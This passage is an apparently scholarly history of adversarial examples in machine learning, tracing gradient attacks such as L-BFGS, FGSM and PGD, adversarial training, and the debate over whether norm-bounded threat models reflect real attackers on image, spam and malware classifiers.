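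The work on smoothness had far more influence. One would expect a network that labels a photograph correctly to give the same label to any copy that looks identical. Szegedy and colleagues searched for copies that the network labelled differently. According to *Wild Patterns*, they expected to need obvious changes to the object or its background, and were surprised that almost invisible ones were enough. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

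In an undated Scale AI interview titled *Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy recalls that he found the first examples in 2011 and left them unpublished for almost two years. He had once planned a paper with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks".

### The smallest change that produces a chosen label

Let x be an image with n pixel values between 0 and 1, f the network, and l a wrong label chosen in advance. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the change r that solves

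minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The second condition keeps every pixel within the range that an image can have. An exact solution is out of reach for a deep network, so they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that follows the gradient and also estimates how the gradient itself changes. Their version keeps each variable within fixed limits. It solves an easier problem:

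minimise c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The loss is low when the network assigns a high probability to the label l. If c is too high, the change stays too small to alter the label, and if c is too low, the change is larger than necessary. The researchers therefore varied c to find the smallest change that worked. The method can miss a smaller one, so the networks may be more fragile than the results suggest.

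They tried the search on small networks that read MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and on AlexNet, which labels photographs from the ImageNet collection. They also tried it on a network with about a billion parameters, trained on some 10 million YouTube images. The search succeeded on every image they tried. AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs in one group "ostrich".

They compared the sizes of perturbations by the root-mean-square change per pixel, √(Σ rᵢ²/n). For AlexNet the average was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary digital image. Perturbations of the digits had to be larger, between 0.058 and 0.14 depending on the network, or roughly 15 to 36 steps.

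### Changes that fool other networks

A change designed to make one network misclassify an image often made other networks misclassify it too. In one experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different numbers of units, on one half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the other. The table gives each network's error rate on test digits.

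| Change to the digits | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A (average 0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transferred poorly to the network trained on different data. Enlarging them made them transfer much better, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of a change matters as well as its size. As in Biggio and colleagues' surrogate attacks, a change that goes well past one classifier's boundary is more likely to cross another's.

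Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation. They guessed that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers, which a random choice of real number would almost never hit although there is one arbitrarily close to every real number. They also calculated limits on how much each layer can magnify a change. A layer φ has a Lipschitz bound L if, for every x and r,

‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L·‖r‖

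Large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds throughout the network would rule them out. The reading-group slides describe this explanation as unpersuasive because the bound covers all possible inputs, while the puzzle concerns what happens close to real images. An audience member suggested that almost any classifier with a great many inputs might have the same problem.

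### How tiny changes add up

A month later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued along those lines in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Designers prefer nearly linear units because they make a network easier to train.

A linear classifier scores an image x by a weighted sum, wᵀx. Adding a change η raises the score by wᵀη. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest increase from

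η = ε·sign(w)

which raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε. With n inputs and an average weight of magnitude m, the score rises by ε·m·n. Suppose that every weight has a magnitude of 0.05 and that ε is 0.01, about two and a half steps of brightness:

| Number of inputs | Increase if every change follows the weights | Typical effect of random ups and downs |
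|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 784 (an MNIST digit) | 0.39 | 0.014 |
| 150,528 (a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels) | 75 | 0.19 |

Random changes mostly cancel out, which would explain why noise does so little harm. Spam researchers had known for a decade that a few well-chosen words could defeat a linear filter, but the new argument concerns changes that are each too small to notice. Spammers cannot make such changes because they cannot add a fraction of a word to a message.

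Linearity could also explain transfer. If networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, a change in the right direction should harm all of them. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a deep network and gave them to two shallow ones: a softmax classifier, which is close to linear, and an RBF network, which responds to closeness to stored points. When the deep network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and the RBF network were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time. If all nine wrong digits were equally likely, two networks would agree about 11% of the time. The researchers thought even the RBF network behaved partly like a linear one, but they did not claim that linearity explained every shared mistake.

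### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single list of weights, but its gradient shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the output. Goodfellow and colleagues used this in place of w:

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the network's training cost, θ its parameters, and y the correct label. The method raises or lowers every pixel by ε, whichever makes the correct label less likely. It needs one gradient calculation, whereas L-BFGS searches step by step. Any wrong label counts as a success, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had chosen one in advance. In the best-known example, a network that was about 60% confident that a photograph showed a panda became 99% confident that it showed a gibbon.

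| Classifier | Data | ε | Error on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% |
| Softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | 0.1 | 87.15% |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Logistic regression misclassified only 1.6% of the 3s and 7s before the attack.

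The budget ε limits the l∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this by the precision of digital images. An image with 8 bits per pixel cannot represent differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should give the same output when every pixel changes by less than that.

This argument fits the panda, where ε was 0.007 and corresponded to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. It does not fit the digits, because a change of 0.25 is about 64 steps of brightness, which any camera records. The researchers gave another reason in a footnote, that each MNIST pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the altered digits. With ε = 0.25, a fully inked pixel stays at 0.75 or above and a blank one at 0.25 or below. With ε = 0.5, the attacker could turn the whole image the same grey. The limit for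 digits thus depends on what people can read rather than on camera precision.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called the choice of norm "reasonable but arbitrary". A change to one corner pixel has the same l∞ norm as an equal change to every pixel, although people notice the second much more easily.

### Training on altered images

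Szegedy and colleagues had already added adversarial examples to the training data, but producing them was slow. The fast method made it practical to create new ones throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of two costs:

½·J(θ, x, y) + ½·J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

The second term penalizes the network for failing to give the altered image its original label. In this technique, called adversarial training, the researchers recalculated the change as the network learned, so the examples reflected its current weaknesses.

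Their maxout network originally misclassified 0.94% of ordinary test digits, and adversarial training reduced this to 0.84%. A larger network misclassified 1.14% without adversarial training and an average of 0.782% with it. That average is about 16 fewer errors per 10,000 digits than the original network made, and is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% that an earlier method had achieved.

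The effect on altered digits was much greater, with the error rate falling from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random changes of the same maximum size made little difference, leaving the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the type of noise. But the 17.9% is for digits altered by the same one-step method used in training, so it does not show how well the network would resist a more thorough search. When the network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

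### Later revisions to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin pointed out that the sum ε·m·n leaves out the score of the unaltered image, which also grows with the number of pixels, so the change in score need not become larger relative to it. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear SVM on each version. Making the SVM misclassify 99% of the digits took a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes.

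Tanay and Griffin also built a case in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Half of each image was random noise, and the other half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier's output did not depend on the noise, so changing the predicted class required turning the black half white or the reverse, which would also change the label a person would give. Linearity and a large number of inputs are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin proposed that these examples arise when the boundary between classes lies very close to the data.

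Experiments on deep networks gave mixed results. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that a linear approximation predicted the outputs well for small changes. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) followed the straight line from an image to its fast-gradient copy in networks made of many linear pieces. The line crossed many pieces, and the gradient along it differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces along such lines, which is hard to square with the idea that ordinary networks are too linear. Perhaps the linear approximation works very close to an image and fails further away. The fast method can still succeed there because it uses only the sign of each pixel's effect.

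The number of inputs may matter after all, though for other reasons. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence that it does. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that networks are vulnerable because they store more features than they have units. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that researchers still have not agreed on a cause.

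### Changes that pay and changes that should not matter

Neither paper describes anyone who gains from a wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues do not mention an attacker's goal, costs or knowledge, and none of their 13 references is about security. They compare their method with hard-negative mining, a way of improving an image classifier by finding the training examples it gets wrong.

Goodfellow and colleagues use the word "adversary" only when they discuss training. Their adversary alters data to increase the network's error, and the network learns to keep that error low. The adversary's only goal is to cause errors, and it can make any change up to a limit, ε, without penalty. The paper cites none of the work on spam, intrusions or malware, not even the evasion attacks that Biggio and colleagues had published the year before.

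After the paper, Goodfellow wrote a post for a wider audience, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, that does describe a real attacker. He gives the example of a spammer and notes that an attacker could work from a surrogate model. But the first reason he gives for studying adversarial examples is that training on them can improve accuracy on ordinary images.

The two lines of research were different despite their similar mathematics. Lowd and Meek's spammer also looks for the accepted input closest to a starting point, but her distance measures what she loses, such as sales. She would send a completely different message if it sold as much. For Szegedy and colleagues, the distance measures how much the image has changed. A large change would not show that the classifier was wrong, because the correct label might have changed too.

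Goodfellow and colleagues' version amounts to a requirement on the classifier:

f(x + δ) = f(x) whenever ‖δ‖∞ < ε

for an image x that the classifier labels correctly and an ε small enough to leave the true label alone. A developer can test this without knowing who might attack or why, and a violation is a fault even if nobody could profit from it. The requirement applies just as much to a program that sorts holiday photographs as to one that guards a building.

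A small norm bound excludes large changes that leave the true label unchanged, and those may be the most useful to an attacker. The padding in Wagner and Soto's mimicry attack would have exceeded any small ε, but the padded attack was still an intrusion.

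## How the norm bound became the standard threat model, 2015 to 2018

In 2014 the norm bound expressed a requirement for image classifiers, that a change too small to alter the true label should not alter the predicted one. By 2018 it had also become the usual description of an attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) inferred a common set of rules from more than fifty papers on defences. Under these rules, the attacker receives an example drawn at random from the data, may add any perturbation whose norm is at most ε, and succeeds if the classifier misclassifies the result.

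### A new meaning of "targeted"

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, still began in the older way, by asking what the attacker wants and knows. They cited the Berkeley taxonomy and Biggio and colleagues' evaluation procedure, but left attacks on training out of their scope. Their attacker has one of four goals:

- to make the network less confident in its answer
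- to get any wrong label (misclassification)
- to produce an input of any kind that gets one chosen label (targeted misclassification)
- to take a particular input and get one chosen label for it (source/target misclassification)

The strongest attacker has the training data and the complete network, while the weakest has only a collection of inputs and their outputs. An attacker between these two, like Lowd and Meek's spammer, can submit her own inputs and see the results.

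In the 2006 taxonomy, "targeted" meant that the attacker cared about one particular input, whereas here it means that the attacker wants one particular wrong label. A spammer with a single advertisement to deliver is targeted in the old sense, but the new sense adds nothing, because a filter with two labels has only one wrong label for each message. Someone who draws random-looking speckles until a network classifies them as a 3 is targeted in the new sense but not the old, because any speckles will do. Only source/target misclassification, which specifies both the input and the wrong label, is targeted in both senses.

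The meaning of "integrity" also broadened. Barreno and colleagues defined an integrity attack as one that gets something harmful accepted, whereas Papernot and colleagues counted any wrong output as a violation of integrity. The broader definition makes sense for classifying the ten digits, since none of them is harmful.

Their attack looks for the smallest change δ that produces the chosen output Y\*:

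minimise ‖δ‖ subject to F(X + δ) = Y\*

"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" left the choice of norm to the application. For handwritten digits, it used the l0 norm, which counts the pixels that changed. The attack calculates how each pixel affects each output, finds the pair of pixels that most favours the chosen label over the others, sets both to full intensity and repeats. It succeeded 97.1% of the time and changed about 32 of the 784 pixels on average.

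Papernot and colleagues wanted to keep this number low for a reason that resembles the older idea of cost. Malware is harder to alter than an image, so they thought an attack that changes fewer features would be easier to use on malware. They also wrote that spammers would profit from avoiding detection, but the formula includes neither profit nor the difficulty of changing a given feature.

### The goals that security researchers kept

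A year later, some of the same researchers published *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey with a much wider scope (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016). It covered attacks on confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy, and devoted a section to attacks on training, which shows that security researchers had not forgotten the older goals.

The survey also suggests why availability received less attention. Papernot and colleagues called it ill defined for a model in isolation, though meaningful for the whole system that uses the model. A researcher testing a trained network on a set of images has no users who could lose access to it.

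In the 2016 survey's own example, an attacker shows a self-driving car something that makes its vision system stop the car at once, and the car blocks the motorway. This is an exploratory availability attack on a learned classifier, a type of attack for which Barreno and colleagues' 2010 survey had no published example. But the 2016 survey's table of attacks on trained models has columns only for integrity and privacy.

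### One defence and three norms

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested a defence called defensive distillation. The defender trains one network in the usual way, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities instead of the original labels. Early tests suggested that this cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

Carlini and Wagner built three new attacks, one each for the l0, l2 and l∞ norms. The attacker knew the whole network and picked in advance which wrong label it should assign. All three attacks succeeded on every image tested, whether or not the network was trained with defensive distillation. On ImageNet, they could make a network assign the wrong label by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

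Carlini and Wagner relied on earlier work for the view that the three norms roughly approximate human perception, and said that no norm does so perfectly. They also gave a more practical reason for using these norms. Most researchers already used one of the three, and the claim that distillation was secure rested on two of them, so an attack had to use those two norms to refute it. Carlini and Wagner recommended that designers of new defences at least test them against the paper's attacks, which probably helped to spread the three norms further.

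The definition of an adversarial example also became narrower. Carlini and other researchers had earlier created sounds that a phone recognizes as spoken commands but people do not. Carlini and Wagner noted that these hidden commands are not, strictly speaking, adversarial examples, because they do not resemble the original input. An attacker would have no reason to care about the distinction, since a phone that executes a hidden command may still open a malicious web page.

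### The worst case as a formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the norm-bounded attacker the form that later work used. They wrote attack and defence as one problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

1. x is an image and y its correct label. L is the network's loss, which is high when the network does badly on the altered image x + δ. θ stands for the network's parameters.
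2. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. In their experiments, it contains every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.
3. "Max" means that the attacker chooses the change in S that causes the highest loss.
4. E is the average of these worst cases over images drawn from the data.
5. "Min" means that the developer chooses the parameters that make this average as low as possible.

In Barreno and colleagues' terms, this is an exploratory game in which the attacker responds to the final classifier. She gains exactly what the developer loses. She can make only changes inside S, and none of them carries a penalty.

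The formula allows S to be any set of changes, not only a norm ball, which contains all changes whose norm is at most a fixed limit. For a spam filter, S could contain every replacement of a word with a synonym, and for a PDF detector, every addition that leaves the malicious code working. Mądry and colleagues chose the l∞ ball to represent similar-looking images, and described better measures of similarity as a direction for future research.

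They approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, or PGD:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any pixel outside its limit to the nearest permitted value. Biggio and colleagues' 2013 evasion attack similarly followed each gradient step with a return to the permitted region. Mądry and colleagues started each search from a random point within the budget.

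They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images to check whether it was missing much worse changes. The searches ended at different altered images, but with similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The similar losses are good evidence about gradient searches, but they cannot rule out a rare, much more damaging change.

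They trained networks on the altered images that PGD found. The table gives the accuracy of these networks:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 steps of brightness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Shorter PGD search | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Longer PGD search | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

Training a network to resist altered images made it less accurate on unaltered ones. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on ordinary photographs classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 87.3% for the network trained on altered images. Small networks sometimes could not learn from the altered images and gave every image the same label.

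### Reasons that researchers gave at the time

The first step was to connect the norm with human perception. Papernot and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the changes must be indistinguishable to people. They then asked 349 people on an online labour market to read altered and unaltered digits. Participants read 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly and 90% of those with fewer than about 14% of their pixels changed. Above that level, the figure fell to 71%. The experiment showed that people could usually still read the digits, but it did not test whether they could tell that the digits had been altered, and a pixel that goes from black to white is easy to notice.

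The same problem applies to the l∞ budget of 0.3 for MNIST, which allows even more visible changes than the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used. The budget for photographs is much easier to justify by what people can perceive than the budget for digits.

The norm bound also became standard because it made a defence's guarantee precise. Mądry and colleagues objected that earlier defences worked against particular attacks without making clear what they guaranteed. With a fixed set S of permitted changes, a low worst-case loss means that no permitted change will fool the network. A fixed bound also makes some false claims easy to spot. Mądry and colleagues pointed to a paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing its network only with the fast gradient sign method. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

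*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) later made the same argument about science in general. A claim of robustness has to be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it, so the defender has to state what the attacker may do. If a defence is claimed to resist l2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that needs a change of 2 does not refute the claim. The rule served this purpose well. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that later attacks had shown to be weaker than reported.

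The earlier models were also precise. Dalvi and colleagues stated the spammer's gains and costs as numbers, and Wagner and Soto defined exactly which series of system calls counted as a successful intrusion. The advantage of the norm bound is that it is easy to check. Anyone can subtract one image from another and measure the difference, but a rewritten intrusion has to be run to see whether it still works.

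Finally, norms are mathematically convenient. Take the linear classifier from the section on reverse engineering, which blocks an input when 2u + 3v exceeds 12. The input u = 4, v = 4 scores 20. If neither feature may change by more than ε, the score can fall by at most 2ε + 3ε = 5ε, so the classifier still blocks the input for any ε below 1.6. This short calculation proves this without trying any attacks. Finding the disguise for a spam message that takes the least effort, by contrast, is a knapsack problem.

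Much of this convenience comes from having continuous features rather than from the norm itself. Lowd and Meek could weight changes to each feature differently just as easily, as long as the features were continuous. Proving robustness is also much harder for deep networks. Carlini and Wagner noted that every earlier attempt had needed approximations, which is one reason they measured robustness with attacks instead.

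Gradients are more useful for training. Danskin's theorem implies that, under certain conditions, the developer can reduce the worst-case loss by finding the attacker's best change to an image and training on the altered image as if it were an ordinary example. The networks in Mądry and colleagues' experiments did not satisfy these conditions exactly, but the loss on altered images still fell steadily.

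### Reasons that came later

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explained the norm bound mainly as a way to get labels for free. A researcher testing a classifier on images outside the data set needs their correct labels, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If an altered image is close enough to one with a known label, the researcher can assume it has the same label.

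Goodfellow thought it was a misconception that the perturbation should be too small to see. He wanted ε to be as large as possible without changing the true label, so that the test would cover as many images as possible.

He also used labels to argue for l∞. He looked for the two MNIST digits with different labels that were closest under each norm, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. He then compared these distances with the size of random noise that changed each pixel by up to 0.3 and left a 4 readable:

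| Norm | Closest digits with different labels | Noise that leaves the label alone |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | 63 | 784 |
| l1 | 19.9 | 116 |
| l2 | 2.83 | 4.8 |
| l∞ | 0.76 | 0.3 |

A budget large enough to include the noise would also let the attacker turn one of the 4s into a 9 under l2, but not under l∞. The l∞ budget must still stay below 0.38, because the image halfway between the two closest digits is 0.38 from each of them, and the rule would otherwise assign it both labels.

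This is a strong reason for using norms in experiments on digits, but it doesn't apply to every kind of input. Goodfellow himself suggested that malware researchers instead use code changes that preserve the program's behavior. Wagner and Soto had already done something similar when they padded an intrusion with calls that didn't affect the attack.

He called the norm bound a "toy game" rather than a model of real attacks, and compared it to the fruit fly, which biologists study because it is convenient. He gave this account four years after the paper that introduced the l∞ rule, so it is partly a reconstruction. That paper justified the rule by the precision of cameras and, for the digits, by the fact that people could still read them. The second reason already assumed that small changes leave the label the same, but the full argument about the expense of labelling came later.

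In 2019, Carlini and colleagues defended robustness to norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement. They agreed that it was "highly limited" and that a classifier could meet it and still fail against realistic attackers. But they considered it almost certain that a classifier that fails it will also fail against more realistic attackers.

A model that fails the norm test is also vulnerable to a realistic attacker if that attacker can make all the same changes and wants the resulting error. Someone who uploads an image file can usually set each pixel as she likes. A spammer cannot add a hundredth of a word, and the attacker in the PDF experiments could add keywords but not remove them. If the attacker cannot make the only small change that fools a detector, the detector fails the norm test but still withstands her. A detector can also withstand a spammer if the disguise needed to fool it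 would cost her more than she gains.

In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) tried to explain why most of the recent work on evasion no longer considered what an attack costs the attacker, as early work had. He thought this was "most likely" due to the surge of interest in image classifiers, because an attacker can alter an image almost instantly and in any way she likes. He contrasted this with intrusion detection, where an attacker may have to keep adapting as the defender develops new features.

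Image collections also don't record what an attacker would gain. MNIST has digits and their labels, but nothing about who would benefit if a network read a 3 as an 8. This can only be part of the explanation, because spam collections don't record spammers' profits either. Dalvi and colleagues made up a gain of 20 and a cost of 1 per word, which they could do because everyone knew what a spammer wanted. Inventing plausible numbers is much harder for an attacker with no obvious purpose.

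### What the rule left out

Compared with the models of 2002 to 2013, the standard rule dropped or fixed six parts of the attacker's situation:

| Part of the model | Earlier example | Under the norm bound |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | A delivered advertisement is worth 20 to one spammer and 3 to another | Success has no stated value |
| Cost of each feature | Losing "watches" hurts the advertisement more than losing "cheap" | Every change within the budget is free |
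| Starting point | An intruder may write any program that does the job | The attacker receives a test example |
| Availability | A dictionary attack makes the user give up on the filter | Only wrong labels count |
| Influence on training | Chaff changes what a traffic detector considers normal | The attacker cannot touch the training data |
| Repeated play | The spammer and the filter respond to each other over several rounds | The defender moves once and the attacker responds once |

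How one reads the results depends heavily on whether the attacker can choose which input to alter. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network classified 89.3% of the digits correctly under the strongest attack in their table, so an attacker who has to alter a randomly chosen digit fails about nine times out of ten. An attacker who can choose the digit can pick one of the other 10.7% and succeed every time.

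Researchers continued to study some of what the table lists, including attacks on training data, which became a separate subject. Goodfellow listed these attacks as a different security problem from adversarial examples. He also argued for making the defender move first, because a defender who moves second can train on the attacks and usually wins, which he did not find very interesting. But a real spam filter can be updated after each attack. Lowd and Meek had found frequent retraining to be the only effective defence against good-word attacks, and a single-round test does not measure its benefit.

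Researchers still specified what the attacker knows, usually making the cautious assumption that she knows the whole network. They also still measured her changes from a starting point. Lowd and Meek's linear cost function is an l1 norm of the change, with a separate weight for each feature. A spammer uses a disguise only if it costs less than she gains, so her gain acts as a budget. An attacker with an ordinary l1 budget is a special case of this spammer, with the same weight for every feature and a single gain chosen by the researcher. The norm bound therefore kept much of the same mathematics but no longer represented how much each change hurts the attacker or how much success is worth to her.

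### Two budgets for the toy filter

The toy filter shows how this can affect a verdict. The spammer wants to deliver "order cheap watches", which scores 4.0. She can make the same five edits as before, replacing "cheap" with "affordable" or adding any of the four good words. Suppose a researcher ignores her costs and counts each edit as one change.

The two strongest edits, replacing "cheap" and adding "meeting", lower the score by 3.2. The filter still blocks the message, so no two edits are enough. Adding "thesis" as well brings the reduction to 4.4, and the message gets through. The three edits cost the spammer 3.5.

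| Spammer's gain | Verdict with a budget of two | Verdict with a budget of three | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | robust | broken | She disguises the message, and it gets through |
| 3 | robust | broken | A disguise costs too much, so the filter blocks her message |

Neither a budget of two nor a budget of three gives the right answer for both spammers, because whether the filter stops a spammer depends on how much the spammer gains. The researcher calls the filter robust with a budget of two, although the spammer who gains 20 gets through, and broken with a budget of three, although it deters the spammer who gains 3.

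The budget can also make a defence look more useful than it is. The retraining described earlier, which weakened "meeting" from −1.5 to −1.0, lets the filter pass the test with a budget of three. But it raises the cost of the cheapest working disguise only from 3.5 to 4.5, so only spammers whose gain lies between those two figures change their behaviour.

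## The dispute over security relevance, 2017 to 2019

By 2017, researchers regularly described small changes to images as a danger to real systems. In their survey *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) wrote that people cannot perceive such changes and counted them among the major risks of using deep networks where safety is critical. Security researchers objected that this literature overlooked a decade of earlier work. A group based mostly at Google asked whether any real attacker would keep changes within a norm bound. One of its members, Goodfellow, had helped introduce the l∞ bound in 2014.

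### Two routes to the same attack

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli complained that a growing number of papers treated 2014 as the start of the field. The machine-learning conference NIPS had held a workshop on the subject in 2007, and another workshop, AISec, was in its tenth year by 2017.

They did not accuse anyone of copying. In their account, Biggio's team wanted to evade spam and malware detectors, Szegedy's wanted to see what deep networks had learned, and both arrived at gradient-based attacks at about the same time. Goodfellow agrees with this account. His earliest written record of Szegedy's results is an e-mail from 2012, the year before either group published, so neither can have taken the idea from the other's paper.

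Biggio and Roli also claim that researchers on deep networks independently rediscovered other things the older field already knew. This claim is harder to prove. One of their examples is the use of surrogate classifiers, which Papernot and colleagues later used against deep networks. Biggio and Roli trace the idea to their own 2013 work, but it is older than that, since the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 simulation trained a copy of the filter. It is less clear that the rediscovery was independent. Five of the six researchers behind the later attack had also written *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, which cites Biggio's evaluation procedure. They knew of this line of research, even if they may not have known the 2013 attack.

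Another example is projected gradient descent, which Biggio and colleagues used in 2013 and Mądry and colleagues in 2017. It was already a standard optimisation method, so both groups could have taken it from the same textbooks. The similarities show that these ideas were not new, but not that the later researchers were unaware of the earlier work. There is also some disagreement about how useful that work was for deep networks. Goodfellow acknowledged the early attempts to protect simpler classifiers but called that problem "very different" from protecting neural networks.

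### Sensitivity and security

Biggio and Roli also had a more practical objection to searching for the smallest change that causes an error. They argued that this search shows how sensitive a classifier is, but that an attacker who can make larger changes will do so to make the classifier confidently wrong. They recommended security evaluation curves instead.

They illustrated this with the vision system of a humanoid robot, which used a deep network to recognise 28 kinds of object, such as cups and detergent bottles. As a defence, the system rejected any image whose representation in the network was too far from those of the training images. This worked only against small changes. With larger changes, the network's representation of a detergent bottle became indistinguishable from that of a cup, so the system accepted the image and misclassified it, although the picture still looked nothing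 like a cup. Testing the defence only with the smallest changes that fooled the original system would not have revealed this failure.

A complete list of the smallest changes contains, in principle, the same information as the curve, so the objection applies mainly to tests that report an average or reuse attacks designed for another classifier. The list and the curve both rest on the assumption that distance limits the attacker.

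### Looking for an attacker who needs invisible changes

Gilmer and colleagues questioned that assumption. They criticized only papers that defend against small changes and claim to improve security, and they distinguished five cases of what real attackers can do to an input. In two of them, the attacker receives a starting point and must change it either in a way nobody can detect (an indistinguishable perturbation) or in a way that may be obvious but keeps the content, such as the person shown in a picture (a content-preserving perturbation). In the other three, the attacker can build any input that would not make a human observer suspicious (non-suspicious), any input that carries particular content, such as an advertisement or working malware (content-constrained), or any input at all (unconstrained).

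Gilmer and colleagues then looked for a real product or service that an attacker could fool only with indistinguishable changes, and found no convincing example. Subtle attacks often have an advantage because they are easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone notices. But if no subtle change works, the attacker can usually make a more obvious one or start from a different input. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match may try to get past an automatic copyright filter by adding a border to the picture or filming a television screen. Viewers can see these changes but don't mind them.

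The most common example in the literature was a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs blow over in the wind, and some pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs on them, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing and misleading signs anyway. An attacker who wants the crash to look like an accident might still have a reason to alter the sign slightly, but knocking it down so that it seems to have blown over might serve that purpose too.

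Malware detection is a better example in one respect, because the attackers are real. But Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that a malware author would start from a randomly chosen malicious file and alter only a few of the detector's features. A malware author can change the program in any way that keeps it working. Gilmer and colleagues added that an imperfect detector can still be useful if it relies on features that are hard for attackers to change. Dalvi and colleagues' model implies the same about spam filters.

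Even for an attacker who needs invisible changes, a norm is a poor guide to what people notice. If a thin white line on a black background is moved sideways by one pixel, hardly anyone would see the difference, but some pixels change from black to white, which is the largest change possible under the l∞ norm.

Gilmer and colleagues explicitly exempted some earlier research on spam, malware and intrusions from their criticism. One of the exempted spam studies limits the attacker's changes with the l0 norm, but gives a realistic reason. Gilmer and colleagues also praised Sculley and colleagues' spam filter because it dealt with misspellings that spammers actually used. They therefore objected to limits that nobody had connected with an attacker, rather than to norms as such.

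### Attacks without any perturbation

Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple check for any set of rules, the test-set attack. The attacker submits unaltered examples until the classifier gets one wrong, then keeps reusing that example. The essay seller in the first section could do this by accident, because the toy filter accepts "affordable thesis" without disguise. Once he notices, he can send the same message to everybody.

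Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked out how much damage this does. If a classifier has an error rate r on ordinary examples, the attacker needs 1/r attempts on average to find a mistake. If she can submit m examples in total, the error rate under attack is about

(m − 1/r) / m

A classifier that is wrong 2% of the time makes its first mistake after about 50 attempts. An attacker who then keeps resubmitting the input that caused the mistake achieves an error rate of about 99.5% over 10,000 attempts. To hold that rate to 5%, the classifier could make only about one mistake per 10,000 ordinary inputs.

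Many of the defences in Gilmer and colleagues' survey made this attack easier because they caused more ordinary errors. On CIFAR-10, for example, the attacker would need about 21 attempts against Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network, but only 8 against the one they trained to resist small changes.

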